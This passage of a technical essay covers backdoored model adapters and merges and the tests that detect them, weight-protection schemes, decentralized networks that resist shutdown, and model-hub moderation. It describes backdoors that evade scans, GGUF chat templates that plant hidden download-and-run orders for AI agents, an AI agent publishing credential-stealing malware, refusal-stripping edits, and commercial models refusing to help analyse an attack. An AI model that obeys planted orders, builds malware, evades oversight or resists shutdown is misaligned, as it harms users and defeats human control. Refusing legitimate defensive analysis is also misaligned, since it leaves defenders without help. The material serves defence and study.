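- The gap between the most effective phrase and the rest catches narrow backdoors.

Suppose nine phrases each let through 2% of attacks and a tenth lets through 90%. The average is only about 11%, but the tenth phrase stands out.

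When the phrases included something close to the trigger, the test separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. When they didn't, it still detected 83–87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The same thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model and the small Llama model, so this test transfers between models better than the weight statistic does.

Choosing the phrases is hard because a backdoor can respond to an unexpected part of its trigger. The Qwen adapter responded 96% of the time to other references to the same series of internet standards, but only 17% to similar references to other standards. The Llama adapter responded to the ordinary word at the start of the trigger. With another trigger made of common English words, the backdoor responded to none of the test's other categories of phrase, and the gap measure failed entirely.

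These adapters only choose between two labels, so testers can easily count unexpected changes. An adapter that writes programs or long answers can misbehave in many more ways, and testers need a way to recognise each one.

Testing a model alone also can't reveal behaviour that exists only after the merge. Chen and colleagues tested ConfGuard, a detector that looks for long runs of unusually confident output, on models with SMOKE backdoors. It caught none of the backdoors before merging, even when the inputs contained the trigger. On the merged models, it scored 78–87 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

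### Testing the exact combination

The merged model therefore needs its own safety test. A set of ordinary harmful requests would be enough to detect TrojanMerge, because the merged model answers most of them without a trigger.

SMOKE is harder to catch because, without the trigger, the merged Qwen model refused every harmful request in the test. ConfGuard succeeded on merged models in tests that included the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know. Such a detector is more useful as a monitor after release, when an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor.

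*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for adapters. It checks about 5% of the points where the adapter connects to the base model and rejects inputs that cause sharp spikes of activity there. It rejected 98.49% of attack inputs on a standard benchmark. Merging an adapter into the base weights can dilute the signals that such a monitor needs, which is a reason to keep the adapter separate.

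Testers should also try published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Ma and colleagues found that merges of Qwen with the mathematics model answered only about 10% of plain harmful requests but 66–76% with six jailbreak templates. Comparable Llama merges answered 22–24%. A Gemma merge answered 2% of plain requests and 60% with the templates, but the unmerged Gemma model was just as vulnerable, at 64%. Testing the base model the same way shows whether the merge caused the weakness.

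### Testing at the precision users will run

Before running a model, many people compress it by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Rounding a weight from 0.37 to 0.40 usually does little harm, but the compressed model is slightly different from the one the tester approved.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that an adapter can pass its tests at full precision and misbehave after someone compresses the base model. The attacker chooses a category of input, such as requests about controlled substances, and needs no trigger phrase. The table gives the share of those inputs on which the adapter made the attacker's chosen decision:

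| Adapter's task | The attacker's decision | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods used in training | Other 4-bit software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Label unsafe requests as safe | 7% | 48–94% | 44% |
| Financial sentiment | Label negative text as neutral | 1% | 94–100% | 40–78% |
| Choosing a software function | Choose a different function | 0% | 88–98% | 44–55% |

At full precision, the honest moderation adapter made the same mistake 7% of the time, so nothing looked wrong. Checking the adapters' sizes wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious ones differed from the honest ones by less than 1%. Compressing to 8 bits produced a weaker effect, with success rates of 12–16%.

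Testing a compressed version of a model before merging can also reveal a backdoor meant to work after the merge. When Chen and colleagues compressed an unmerged SMOKE model to 8 bits, it answered 92% of harmful requests that included the trigger and 73% of those that did not.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired test for compressed models. The tester runs the model on the same labelled examples at full precision and after compression, then counts the decisions in each category that were right before compression and wrong afterwards. If the moderation adapter is tested on 60 unsafe requests and the limit for new mistakes is 12.5%, eight are enough to reject it. Counting by category matters because an adapter that gets one of eight functions completely wrong can still have an overall accuracy of up to 87.5%.

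The paired test caught the malicious adapters 99–100% of the time and rejected honest ones at most 4% of the time. But the limit for the finance and function adapters was a high 50%. Some attacks succeeded only 33–50% of the time with versions of the compression methods that the attacker hadn't trained on, and this limit would probably have let several of those attacks pass. A lower limit would reject more honest adapters, because ordinary compression also causes mistakes.

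### Subtracting a suspected backdoor

If someone had two copies of a model that differed only in a backdoor, the difference between their weights would be the backdoor's task vector, and subtracting it from the backdoored copy would restore the clean model. A person merging downloaded models doesn't have the clean copy, so they have to estimate which directions in weight space are harmful.

Ma and colleagues' method, SubSafe-Merge, removes the part of each task vector that lies along the refusal directions from their scan, then merges the rest. For example, if a task vector is (3, 4) and the suspected direction lies along the first weight, the method adds only (0, 4), which keeps any useful change in the second weight.

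When the uncensored model was merged into Qwen, the method reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 46% to 18%, slightly below the base model's 20%. For Llama, the share fell from 31% to 18%. Scores on mathematics problems barely changed. For Mistral, the method brought the share back to the base model's 48% but hardly improved the model's resistance to an automated jailbreak.

SubSafe-Merge has the same weakness as the scan. For the model uncensored by further training, it reduced the share only from 47% to 45%. The experiments also tested models that had openly lost their refusals, so they don't show that subtraction removes a backdoor with a secret trigger.

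Other repairs work on some attacks and fail on others:

| Repair | SMOKE model, repaired before merging | Adapter that misbehaves after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the smallest weights | Removed the backdoor | Left 68–99% success after deleting 30% |
| Training on trusted examples | Exposed the backdoor but left it in place | Reduced success to 0–6% |
| Halving the adapter's strength | Not tested | Reduced success to 0.2–30%, with a large loss of accuracy on the finance task |

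Chen and colleagues also diluted the SMOKE model by giving every model in the merge equal weight. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with two models, 17% with four and not at all with six. But dilution also weakens the skills each model was meant to add.

Leaving out a suspect model is usually better than repairing it. It is also easy, because the user can rebuild the merge without that model's task vector and doesn't have to retrain anything.

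### An acceptance procedure

Someone who wants to use a stranger's model or adapter can combine the checks as follows:

1. **Identify it.** Record the maker, the exact version and the base model, and verify the base by its hash. Reject the contribution if a more trustworthy source offers something similar.
2. **Scan it.** Use a weight scanner set up for the same base model and adapter rank. Investigate an alarm, but don't skip the later tests if there isn't one.
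3. **Test it alone.** Compare it with its base model on its stated task, general knowledge and harmful requests. Then repeat some of the tests with many different phrases added. An unexplained loss of knowledge or safety is a reason to reject it.
4. **Build the final version.** Merge everything at the intended strengths and compress the result with the software that users will run. Repeat the safety tests, including jailbreaks, and run the paired test for each important category.
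5. **Leave out one contribution at a time.** If the merge fails, rebuild it without each contribution in turn. Five contributions require only five more builds.
6. **Test again after any change.** A new adapter, a different strength or another compression method can produce behaviour that the earlier tests couldn't show.
7. **Keep watching.** Monitor inputs after release, and require a person's approval before the model can take an action that would be costly to reverse.

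The fifth step identifies a dangerous combination but may not show which contribution is responsible. In the invented example, leaving out either contribution raises the score from 4 to 7, so the user should reject both unless other evidence clears one. Poor performance after merging doesn't prove there was an attack, because some owners deliberately make their weights hard to merge.

As with the canary test for leaks, passing more tests lowers the ceiling on the failure rate, but only for requests like those tested. The ceiling doesn't apply to requests containing a secret trigger, because the test requests may not contain anything like it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

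The procedure therefore can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. It is reasonable for a writing assistant whose mistakes a person will notice. Users who need an adapter to approve payments or block attacks on other software should train their own on data they have checked, or get one from a maker they can hold responsible.

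## Letting people use a model without taking or merging its weights

Accuracy shaping and similar schemes fail if members can pass on the full model. The simplest protection is for one trusted party to keep the weights and answer everyone's queries. But rivals may not agree on whom to trust, and a large model may need more hardware than any one member owns.

### Splitting a model among many machines

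*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a network in which nobody holds the whole model. Each participant runs a few consecutive layers, called a slice, and passes the results to whoever runs the next slice. A participant could still collect every slice by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the network keeps changing the weights so that slices collected at different times don't work together.

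Let V be the last weight matrix in one slice and U the first in the next. A random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹ cancel out, so

V U = V (T T⁻¹) U = (V T)(T⁻¹ U)

At regular intervals, the participant with the first slice picks a new T and replaces V with VT. Its neighbour replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T and its inverse.

Suppose the first slice outputs (3, 1) and the second multiplies these numbers by 2 and 5 and adds the results, which gives 11. If T turns (a, b) into (−b, a), the first slice outputs (−1, 3) and the second slice's weights become −5 and 2. The answer is still 5 + 6 = 11. But an attacker who combined the old first slice with the new second slice would get −15 + 2 = −13.

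The changes accumulate. A slice taken after the first change contains VT₁, while its neighbour taken after the third contains T₃⁻¹T₂⁻¹T₁⁻¹U. To join them, the attacker needs T₂T₃. It may have seen T₃ if it took part in the third change, but T₂ is no longer available. If only one change separated the slices, the attacker would have the matrix it needed, so newcomers must wait two steps before they get a slice.

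The slices are even harder to combine in transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer has shortcuts that add earlier results to later ones, and the method puts matrices on these shortcuts to tie the changes at one end of a slice to those at the other. An attacker therefore needs all the slices from within three consecutive steps and can't match them up in pairs.

The reported overhead is small. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, transforming the weights every 30 seconds made answers about 3% slower and took 10% more graphics memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. After 10,000 transformations, the model still predicted text as well as before, although low-precision versions needed a high-precision copy of the weights on disk to prevent rounding errors from building up. During training, a transformation every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time. Training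 also needs a method of updating weights that can follow the transformations, which rules out the widely used Adam. All these tests simulated the network on one machine, so real connections could add overhead.

### The odds of collecting every slice

Suppose an attacker controls a share p of the machines, and the network runs R copies of each of S slices. The paper estimates the attacker's chance of extracting the model within N steps:

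without transformations: (1 − (1 − p)^(RN))^S, or roughly (pRN)^S

with transformations: roughly (N − 2) × (3pR)^S

If p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 16, the rough formula without transformations reaches 1 after 100 steps, which the paper treats as the point where an attack is likely to work. The exact formula gives only a 0.07% chance of success after 100 steps, but 50% after 316 and 90% after 500. With transformations, the chance after a million steps is about 10⁶ × 0.03¹⁶, or 4 in 10¹⁹. If a step lasts 30 seconds, an attacker has a 50% chance within three hours without transformations, and almost no chance after nearly a year with them.

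That tiny number is very sensitive to the assumptions. The exact version of the second formula gives these results when one assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Chance of extraction after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 7 slices instead of 16 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Attacker controls 1% of the machines | 0.04% |
| Attacker controls 2% of the machines | 96% |
| No weights that link both ends of a slice | Almost certain |

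In a network of 1,000 machines, 2% is only 20, and an attacker can spread them over several Sybil identities. The formula assumes that the network reassigns slices at every step. The network can improve on these odds by letting machines keep their slices, as the paper recommends, so that an attacker can't quickly exchange one slice for another.

The formula also leaves out participants who would sell their slices. A buyer needs a willing seller for every slice at about the same time, but paid strangers have little reason to refuse. If a different participant ran each copy of a slice and 30% of participants would sell, a buyer would have a 63% chance of finding all 16 slices at once.

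An attacker may also be able to work out the missing matrices if the same input passes through the network at two different times. According to the paper, this is impractical because the network sends requests to random copies of each slice. That is less reassuring if the attacker is also a customer who can submit the same request many times.

To test whether someone could rebuild the billion-parameter model from slices collected at different times, the researchers combined mismatched layers and tried to repair the result with further training. The combined model started out no better than one with random weights. Reaching a modest standard of text prediction took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and a stricter standard took about 80%.

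The measurement covers only one kind of repair on one small model, and a cleverer method might need less computation. All eight researchers work for Pluralis, which builds such networks, so tests by outsiders would be more valuable than usual. Pluralis's description of its 8.6-billion-parameter open run doesn't mention the transformations.

### Releasing weights that are hard to merge

An owner may be happy to let people run a model but not merge it into another one. The same cancelling trick works inside a single model. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, for a total of 6. The owner changes these weights to 20 and 0.3, which leaves the total at 6. Someone else fine-tunes the original model, and its weights become 2.2 and 3.1, for a total of about 6.8. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones gives 2.1 × 3.05, or about 6.4, which is between the two models'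 totals. Averaging them with the altered weights gives 11.1 × 1.7, or about 18.9.

PaRaMS, a method from 2025, rescales weights like this in a model's attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to one another. It also shuffles the order of units in other layers. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which leaves those other layers unchanged but uses secret matrices to mix the attention weights more thoroughly. The owner can give these matrices to anyone allowed to merge the model.

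Wang and colleagues merged pairs of image classifiers, one protected and one not. They then tried to undo the protection by realigning the weights. Averaged over all the pairs, the merged models' accuracy was:

| Protection | No protection | Protected | Protected, then realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| MergeLock | 85% | 6% | 11% |

MergeLock lost its advantage when *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that defeats both methods without needing to know which one the owner used. In merges of eight image classifiers, MergeLock reduced accuracy on the protected task from 67.2% to 5.1%, and the attack restored it to 66.4%. The attack works because fine-tuning changes a model very little, so the protected weights are almost entirely a disguised copy of the public base model. Comparing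 them with the base model reveals how they were disguised.

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, which pushes the attention weights further from those of the base model during fine-tuning. They report that it stops their attack, but MergeLock also withstood the attack its inventors tried.

The same weakness might affect a sliced network that fine-tunes a public model. An attacker who could compare each slice with the public original might be able to remove the accumulated transformations and combine slices from different times. The stitching experiments in *Unextractable Protocol Models* tested only repair by further training. A model trained from scratch is safer in this respect because it has no public original to compare it with.

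### Changing what the model learns

Other methods alter the model itself, so there is no disguise to remove. MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, has two stages:

1. The owner fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the new skill over many small changes.
2. The owner finds the layers the model can least afford to lose and leaves them alone. In the remaining layers, it resets some of the most important weights to their values in the base model.

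The protected model keeps enough of the skill to work alone, but merging weakens and disturbs what is left. Merging by adding task vectors lowered average accuracy on the protected image tasks from 84% to 40%. The results varied widely. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99% to 11%, but simply averaging the models' weights lowered accuracy on car types only from 82% to 77%. For a Mistral language model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero.

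MergeGuard also makes the model it protects less accurate. Chen and colleagues put the loss at under 1.5%, but their results show a drop of more than four percentage points on two of the eight image tasks. They also tried two attacks that took the defence into account. The more successful one raised average accuracy to 65%, but the base model scores 65% without any fine-tuning, so the attacker gained nothing from the owner's work.

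None of these methods suits adapters. MergeGuard's design excludes them, and MergeLock breaks them, because the owner transforms the adapter while the base model it attaches to stays the same. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, found that adapters protected with MergeLock scored only about 4–6% even when used alone. Their own method, TRAP², relies on the fact that merging usually changes an adapter's strength. Averaging two adapters, for instance, applies each at half strength. TRAP² trains the adapter to work at full strength and fail at other strengths, by minimising

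loss at full strength − λ × loss at other strengths

where λ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for protection. The second loss uses a strength picked at random for each training step, which makes a step take 1.72 times as long.

On eight image tasks, the protected adapters averaged 88% accuracy alone, the same as ordinary ones. When Jang and colleagues merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones, accuracy fell to 23–42%, depending on the merging method, compared with 48–55% when none were protected. This test overstates the protection's benefit, because merging eight adapters even without protection lost most of their improvement over the base model, which scores 42%. The results for fully fine-tuned models are more convincing, because the best merging method scored 62% without protection and 38% with it.

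Retraining the merged model did not recover much performance. Further training on some examples of the task brought merges containing a protected adapter to 45%, compared with 57% for unprotected merges. A more elaborate recovery method brought them to 49%, compared with 74% for unprotected merges. An attacker with more data and computing power might do better.

### Ways around these protections

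A person who wants two models' skills can keep both models and send each question to the more suitable one instead of merging them. This takes more memory, but the protected model still works normally because nobody has altered it.

They can also imitate the protected model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. All the merge defences are vulnerable to this, because they deliberately preserve the model's answers. Chen and colleagues exclude imitation because they say free-riders are unwilling to pay for it. Hobbyists may be unwilling, but a company might find imitation much cheaper than collecting the original data. Customers of a sliced network could also imitate it. The 60% estimate doesn't cover this, because it measures only what it takes to repair stolen weights.

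These defences therefore deter casual merging, but a determined competitor still has several ways around them. A saboteur could also use them by publishing a useful adapter that secretly ruins every merge it joins, since TRAP² can damage the other adapters' skills as well as its own. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse TRAP² to disrupt merging, and recommend that owners label protected adapters.

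### What exclusion pays for and what it prevents

The first argument for withholding a model's weights is financial. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a system called protocol learning, in which participants train a model together and receive rights to use it in proportion to the computing they provide. They can sell these rights. Long, who later led the work on sliced networks at Pluralis, argues that the rights are worthless if a company can take the weights and run the model more cheaply in its own data centre.

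Long doubts that volunteers could do the job instead. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in 2020, while the chips Meta planned to have bought by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would draw. This shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, but Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, and a training network might not attract as much. Pluralis' *A Third Path* adds that open-source AI currently depends on wealthy companies giving away their models, which they could stop doing.

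Exclusion also deters free-riders, who can no longer wait for a free copy. But people can fake work to earn shares, so the network still has to check contributions, for example with Gauntlet.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges that its method prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without risking a takedown. Outsiders could still test the model's answers, but they couldn't scan its weights for a backdoor. The paper suggests that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish measurements of its behaviour. This works only if those participants are willing to report problems even when doing so would reduce their own income.

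Correcting a model also becomes harder. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in an open-weight model can retrain its own copy that day, but in a sliced network it has to persuade the other participants. Restoring an earlier version requires compatible backups of every slice. The network would have to keep transforming those backups too, or an attacker could collect them one at a time.

Merge protection prevents honest reuse as well as theft. Feng and colleagues could build their systems from up to 32 researchers' models only because those models could be combined. A disguise like MergeLock's can also defeat a safety scan that compares a model's weights with those of its base model, although ordinary tests of the model's answers still work. But merge protection also makes it harder for attackers to use a malicious merge to extract personal data that a model has memorised.

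These are the main choices for a group that has a finished model:

| Arrangement | Can it exclude people who don't contribute or pay? | Can outsiders inspect the weights? | Who can switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted host | Yes | If the host allows it | The host |
| Sliced network | Yes, while the protection holds | No | Enough participants acting together |
| Published weights that resist merging | Only from merging, and not reliably | Yes, but a disguise may hinder comparisons | Nobody |
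| Ordinary published weights | No | Yes | Nobody |

A consortium of hospitals or banks would usually do better with a trusted host than with a sliced network, because its members know one another and can sign contracts, and the host can let an independent auditor examine the weights. A sliced network makes more sense when no participant can afford to run the model and none trusts another to hold it.

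### A model that nobody can switch off

Long considers the difficulty of shutting a model down the most serious risk of protocol learning. A company can turn off its own servers, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to leave at about the same time and newcomers would have to stay away, although both could earn money by taking part. Long also suggests that a highly capable model might influence people to contribute more machines.

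The spare copies that protect a network from unreliable participants also protect it from a shutdown. In the example with 16 slices and ten copies of each, if half of the machines left at random, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one copy of every slice remained, and the network could make new copies from those. Even if 70% left, the chance would be 63%. If every copy of one slice disappeared, the model would stop working unless somebody had a backup.

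Better checks on contributions can make shutdown harder too. Long suggests that outsiders could halt a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it and sending bad updates, if they were willing to lose the deposits that participants pay. If the network could easily detect every false update, this would fail, and outsiders might have to physically disrupt the communication lines. Sending bad updates would also work only during training, and people with worse motives could do the same to a harmless project.

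Long nevertheless concludes that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because the training data and methods would be public, no single company would control the model, and nobody could take the weights and remove their safeguards. The last point is an advantage over open-weight models, which nobody can recall either. But the participants who govern the network might vote to remove the safeguards if customers would pay more for a model without them.

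The more control a network's founders give up, the harder the network is to stop. Pluralis' own machines admitted newcomers and averaged the weights during its 8.6-billion-parameter run, so the company could have halted the training. Founders who want to keep a way to stop the model without relying on one company could write the network's software to stop serving the model unless several independent organisations renewed their approval every week. Participants could alter the software to ignore this rule, so the network would also need to refuse connections from altered copies. Both safeguards would need to be in place before the model became valuable enough for people to resist them.

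## Setting the rules of a public model hub

Nobody can recall published weights, but most people get them from a few websites, which can decide what to host. It is hard for a public model hub to write rules that restrict only malicious users, because its uploaders and downloaders are largely the same people. Someone may download a model and then upload an altered version, so a rule that hinders malicious uploaders usually hinders honest ones too.

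### How three hubs came by their rules

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines Hugging Face, the software platform GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. All three wrote important rules only after a public dispute.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for extremism, then used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run it with a click, but staff later blocked it completely.

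One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge a tool: by what its maker intended, how people have used it, or what it could do. Intention is the easiest to judge, because the maker usually describes the model. Most use happens off the hub, so the hub has to monitor it or rely on reports. Judging capability takes expert testing. Hugging Face's August 2023 policy mixes intention and use by restricting both content "designed" for certain purposes and content that harms others.

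GitHub faced the same problem with security software. In 2021 it removed code demonstrating flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system that hackers were already attacking. Security researchers often publish such code once a fix is available, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then drafted a rule that would have banned tools that support ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. GitHub can apply this rule because the misuse happens on its machines. It can also block automated downloads while still letting researchers download the code by hand.

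GitHub was stricter with DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude images from photographs of women. It removed copies in 2019, but several were available on the site in autumn 2023.

In 2023 Civitai banned sexual images of real people and promised that a moderator would check new images from any model marked as depicting a real person. But it relied on uploaders to mark their own models, and someone making a model of a former partner has a strong reason not to mark it. When Civitai began removing models, one user spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models they had liked, in case those were removed too. Announcing removals in advance can therefore lead users to make more copies.

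### Scanning files after every change

Hugging Face had about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3.27 million on 26 November 2026. No staff could check them all, so the hub depends on automatic scans.

Some models are especially risky because loading them requires running code supplied with them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found around 45,000 repositories with such code on five hubs. A user who agrees to trust the code lets it do anything other software on the computer can do.

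Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, so at most about 2% needed custom code. The hub has since grown by roughly 3,600 repositories a day. If a similar share of new uploads contain custom code, that is about 75 a day, and a small team could read the code from new accounts.

A recent case shows what that team would be looking for. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a fake Llama model designed to steal passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The security firm JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model, then tested it on its own machine and published its own keys by mistake. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with another malicious model, which contained no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories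 that day, and JFrog found no victims. The account kept the same number when its name changed, so a hub can attach warnings to the number.

Two days later, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. That is about one model in 650,000, but the true rate may be higher because a scan can find only the kinds of attack it looks for. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models on a personal computer.

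A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. One attacker wrote a template that responded to a trigger phrase by adding a fake order for an AI agent to download and run a script. The user would not see this order in the chat window.

The other attacker, an account called Mir2k, worked in two stages:

1. It uploaded two uncensored models with a program for controlling Windows computers hidden after the weights. Software that loads a model never reads that part of the file.
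2. Days later, it changed the chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. The command unpacked the hidden program and started it.

Neither a scan of the templates at upload nor a test of the weights would have found anything wrong. But a scanner could have caught the first stage, because a GGUF file records where its weights end, and any data after that point is suspicious. The loader for safetensors, another common format, rejects files with extra data. A hub could likewise reject GGUF files with extra data on upload, and scan the whole repository again whenever anyone changes it. Downloaders can protect themselves by pinning the version they have checked, so that later changes don't reach them automatically.

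### How much a good record is worth

Users often check a model's popularity before downloading it. In 2026 a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face reached about 244,000 recorded downloads. The number of victims may have been lower because, as Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and an attacker could automate downloads to make a repository look popular. Siddiq and colleagues warn that users who see a verified badge or a high download count may ignore warnings. A hub could hide the download counts of new repositories until it has removed suspicious downloads, and reserve well-known companies' names for verified accounts.

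An attacker can also earn a real reputation. The best-known example is the attack on xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021 and eventually gained the right to publish new versions. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same party, had pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

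Jia Tan behaved harmlessly for more than two years and Mir2k for only days, but both waited until they could do the most damage by changing something people already had. Past behaviour helps predict carelessness, because careless people keep making mistakes, but it is much less useful for predicting an attack by someone who can choose when to stop behaving well.

Suppose a hub stops scanning an account's changes after a year without complaints, and keeping up a useful-looking account costs an attacker $50 a month. The attacker then spends $600 to avoid scanning, so an attack worth $5,000 is profitable. If the hub keeps scanning and catches 90% of malicious changes, the same attack is worth only $500 on average, and the attacker loses money. Extending the one-year probation would raise the attacker's costs, but honest newcomers would have to serve it too. AI agents probably make probation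 less effective, because they can produce useful contributions cheaply.

Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker can also exploit someone else's reputation, by hijacking a trusted maintainer's account and uploading a malicious version to a popular repository. A hub can use reputation to decide which uploads to examine first, but it shouldn't exempt anyone from checks. For widely used repositories, it could require a second maintainer to approve each change. The two maintainers must be independent, or an attacker could use Sybil identities to approve their own changes.

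Identity checks make it harder for an expelled attacker to return, but they also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as political satirists. A reasonable compromise is to check organisations that use a well-known name and people who publish code that runs on other people's computers. Others could still use a pseudonym to upload weights that contain no code.

### Models with their safeguards removed

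In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many are labelled "abliterated", meaning someone has edited the weights to stop the model from refusing requests.

The platform's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The August 2023 version already had a similar ban. Both bans depend largely on what a model is designed for, which isn't clear just from the fact that its refusals have been removed.

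In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other accounts that were openly advertised for cyberattacks stayed up too. The makers of one said it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one model. If it removed that model because of its name, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

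Supporters of hosting these models give several reasons:

- **User choice.** Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship". He says that removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine".
- **Research.** Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses. Altered models are useful for studying this. Ma and colleagues, for example, needed public versions without refusals to build their scan for unsafe models.
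- **Defence.** In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because the records contained malicious code, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports. The company used GLM 5.2 instead, an open-weight model that it could run without sending the data elsewhere.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence for open weights but weaker evidence for uncensored versions, because SiliconANGLE doesn't report that anyone had removed GLM 5.2's safeguards.

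George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, objects that anyone can now get nearly the best capabilities without safeguards, whatever they intend to do. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the results to everyone. Stokel-Walker also cites tests by the AI company Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version of the model with its restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. Arditi says he feels "a bit torn" about the issue.

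Woodward's distinction is probably the most useful for a hub. Removing a download won't stop an expert, but it may stop someone who lacks the skill or hardware to alter a large model. How much harm that prevents depends on what the model can do. A hub might need a special rule for an uncensored model that can attack current browsers, but it doesn't need one for a model that can only write poetry.

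The hub could avoid the expense of testing thousands of altered models by testing each powerful base model once, since removing refusals mostly changes a model's willingness to comply rather than its capability. If a base model exceeds a set level of ability in cyberattacks, the hub could apply stricter rules to all its uncensored derivatives. Uploaders couldn't avoid these rules by renaming a model.

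A hub that removes a model also needs to find its copies, because compressed versions of uncensored models outnumber the originals. It should check the repositories that list the removed model as their source. It should also look for models with nearly the same weights, because some uploaders won't say where their model came from.

### What licences and gates can enforce

Many developers use licences to try to control derivatives of their models. OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbid uses such as predicting who will commit a crime, covered 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories in September 2022 and 9.81% four months later. Hugging Face's policy allows it to remove content that violates any applicable licence.

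In 2023 the hub removed a model that could apparently imitate China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Staff cited a licence on the underlying software that banned religious and political activities. It is unclear who complained. In 2021 GitHub had received requests from China to remove similar software on the grounds that it broke Chinese law, but apparently left much of it available outside China.

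Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face has no closed list of licences that it will enforce. It might therefore have to interpret the licence of Falcon 180B, which forbids harming "living beings", or that of Baichuan 2, which forbids breaking Chinese law. A hub that enforces every clause lets each developer write part of its content policy. The hub would be more predictable if it published a list of the restrictions it will enforce, such as a ban on sexual images of real people, and left other disputes to the developers and the courts.

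The licence still applies after someone copies the weights, but to enforce it the owner has to discover the violation, identify the user and sue. This may work against a company that sells a product under its own name, but it is far less likely to work against someone running the model privately. *Don't Trust the Label* found that restrictions also usually get lost between model and application. A hub could reduce these losses by copying the base model's licence to every declared derivative, but it can't do this for copies on other sites.

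On Hugging Face, an uploader can gate a model so that people must accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading it. Courts generally give more weight to explicit agreement than to terms a visitor never has to accept. But Gorwa and Veale found that hubs didn't verify the contact details, and they suggest that the gate may amount to "friction theatre".

Even gated access with real checks works only while everyone approved keeps the model private. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it, the chance that someone does is about 5% with 50 people and 86% with 2,000. Gating therefore suits a small group of vetted researchers better than a popular release.

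The hub has more lasting control over the services it runs itself. It can turn off a model's demonstration page, stop offering one-click deployment, or leave the model out of its search results and lists of popular models. These measures can deter casual users even after others have copied the weights. Researchers keep their access, so the measures are a sensible first response when the danger is uncertain.

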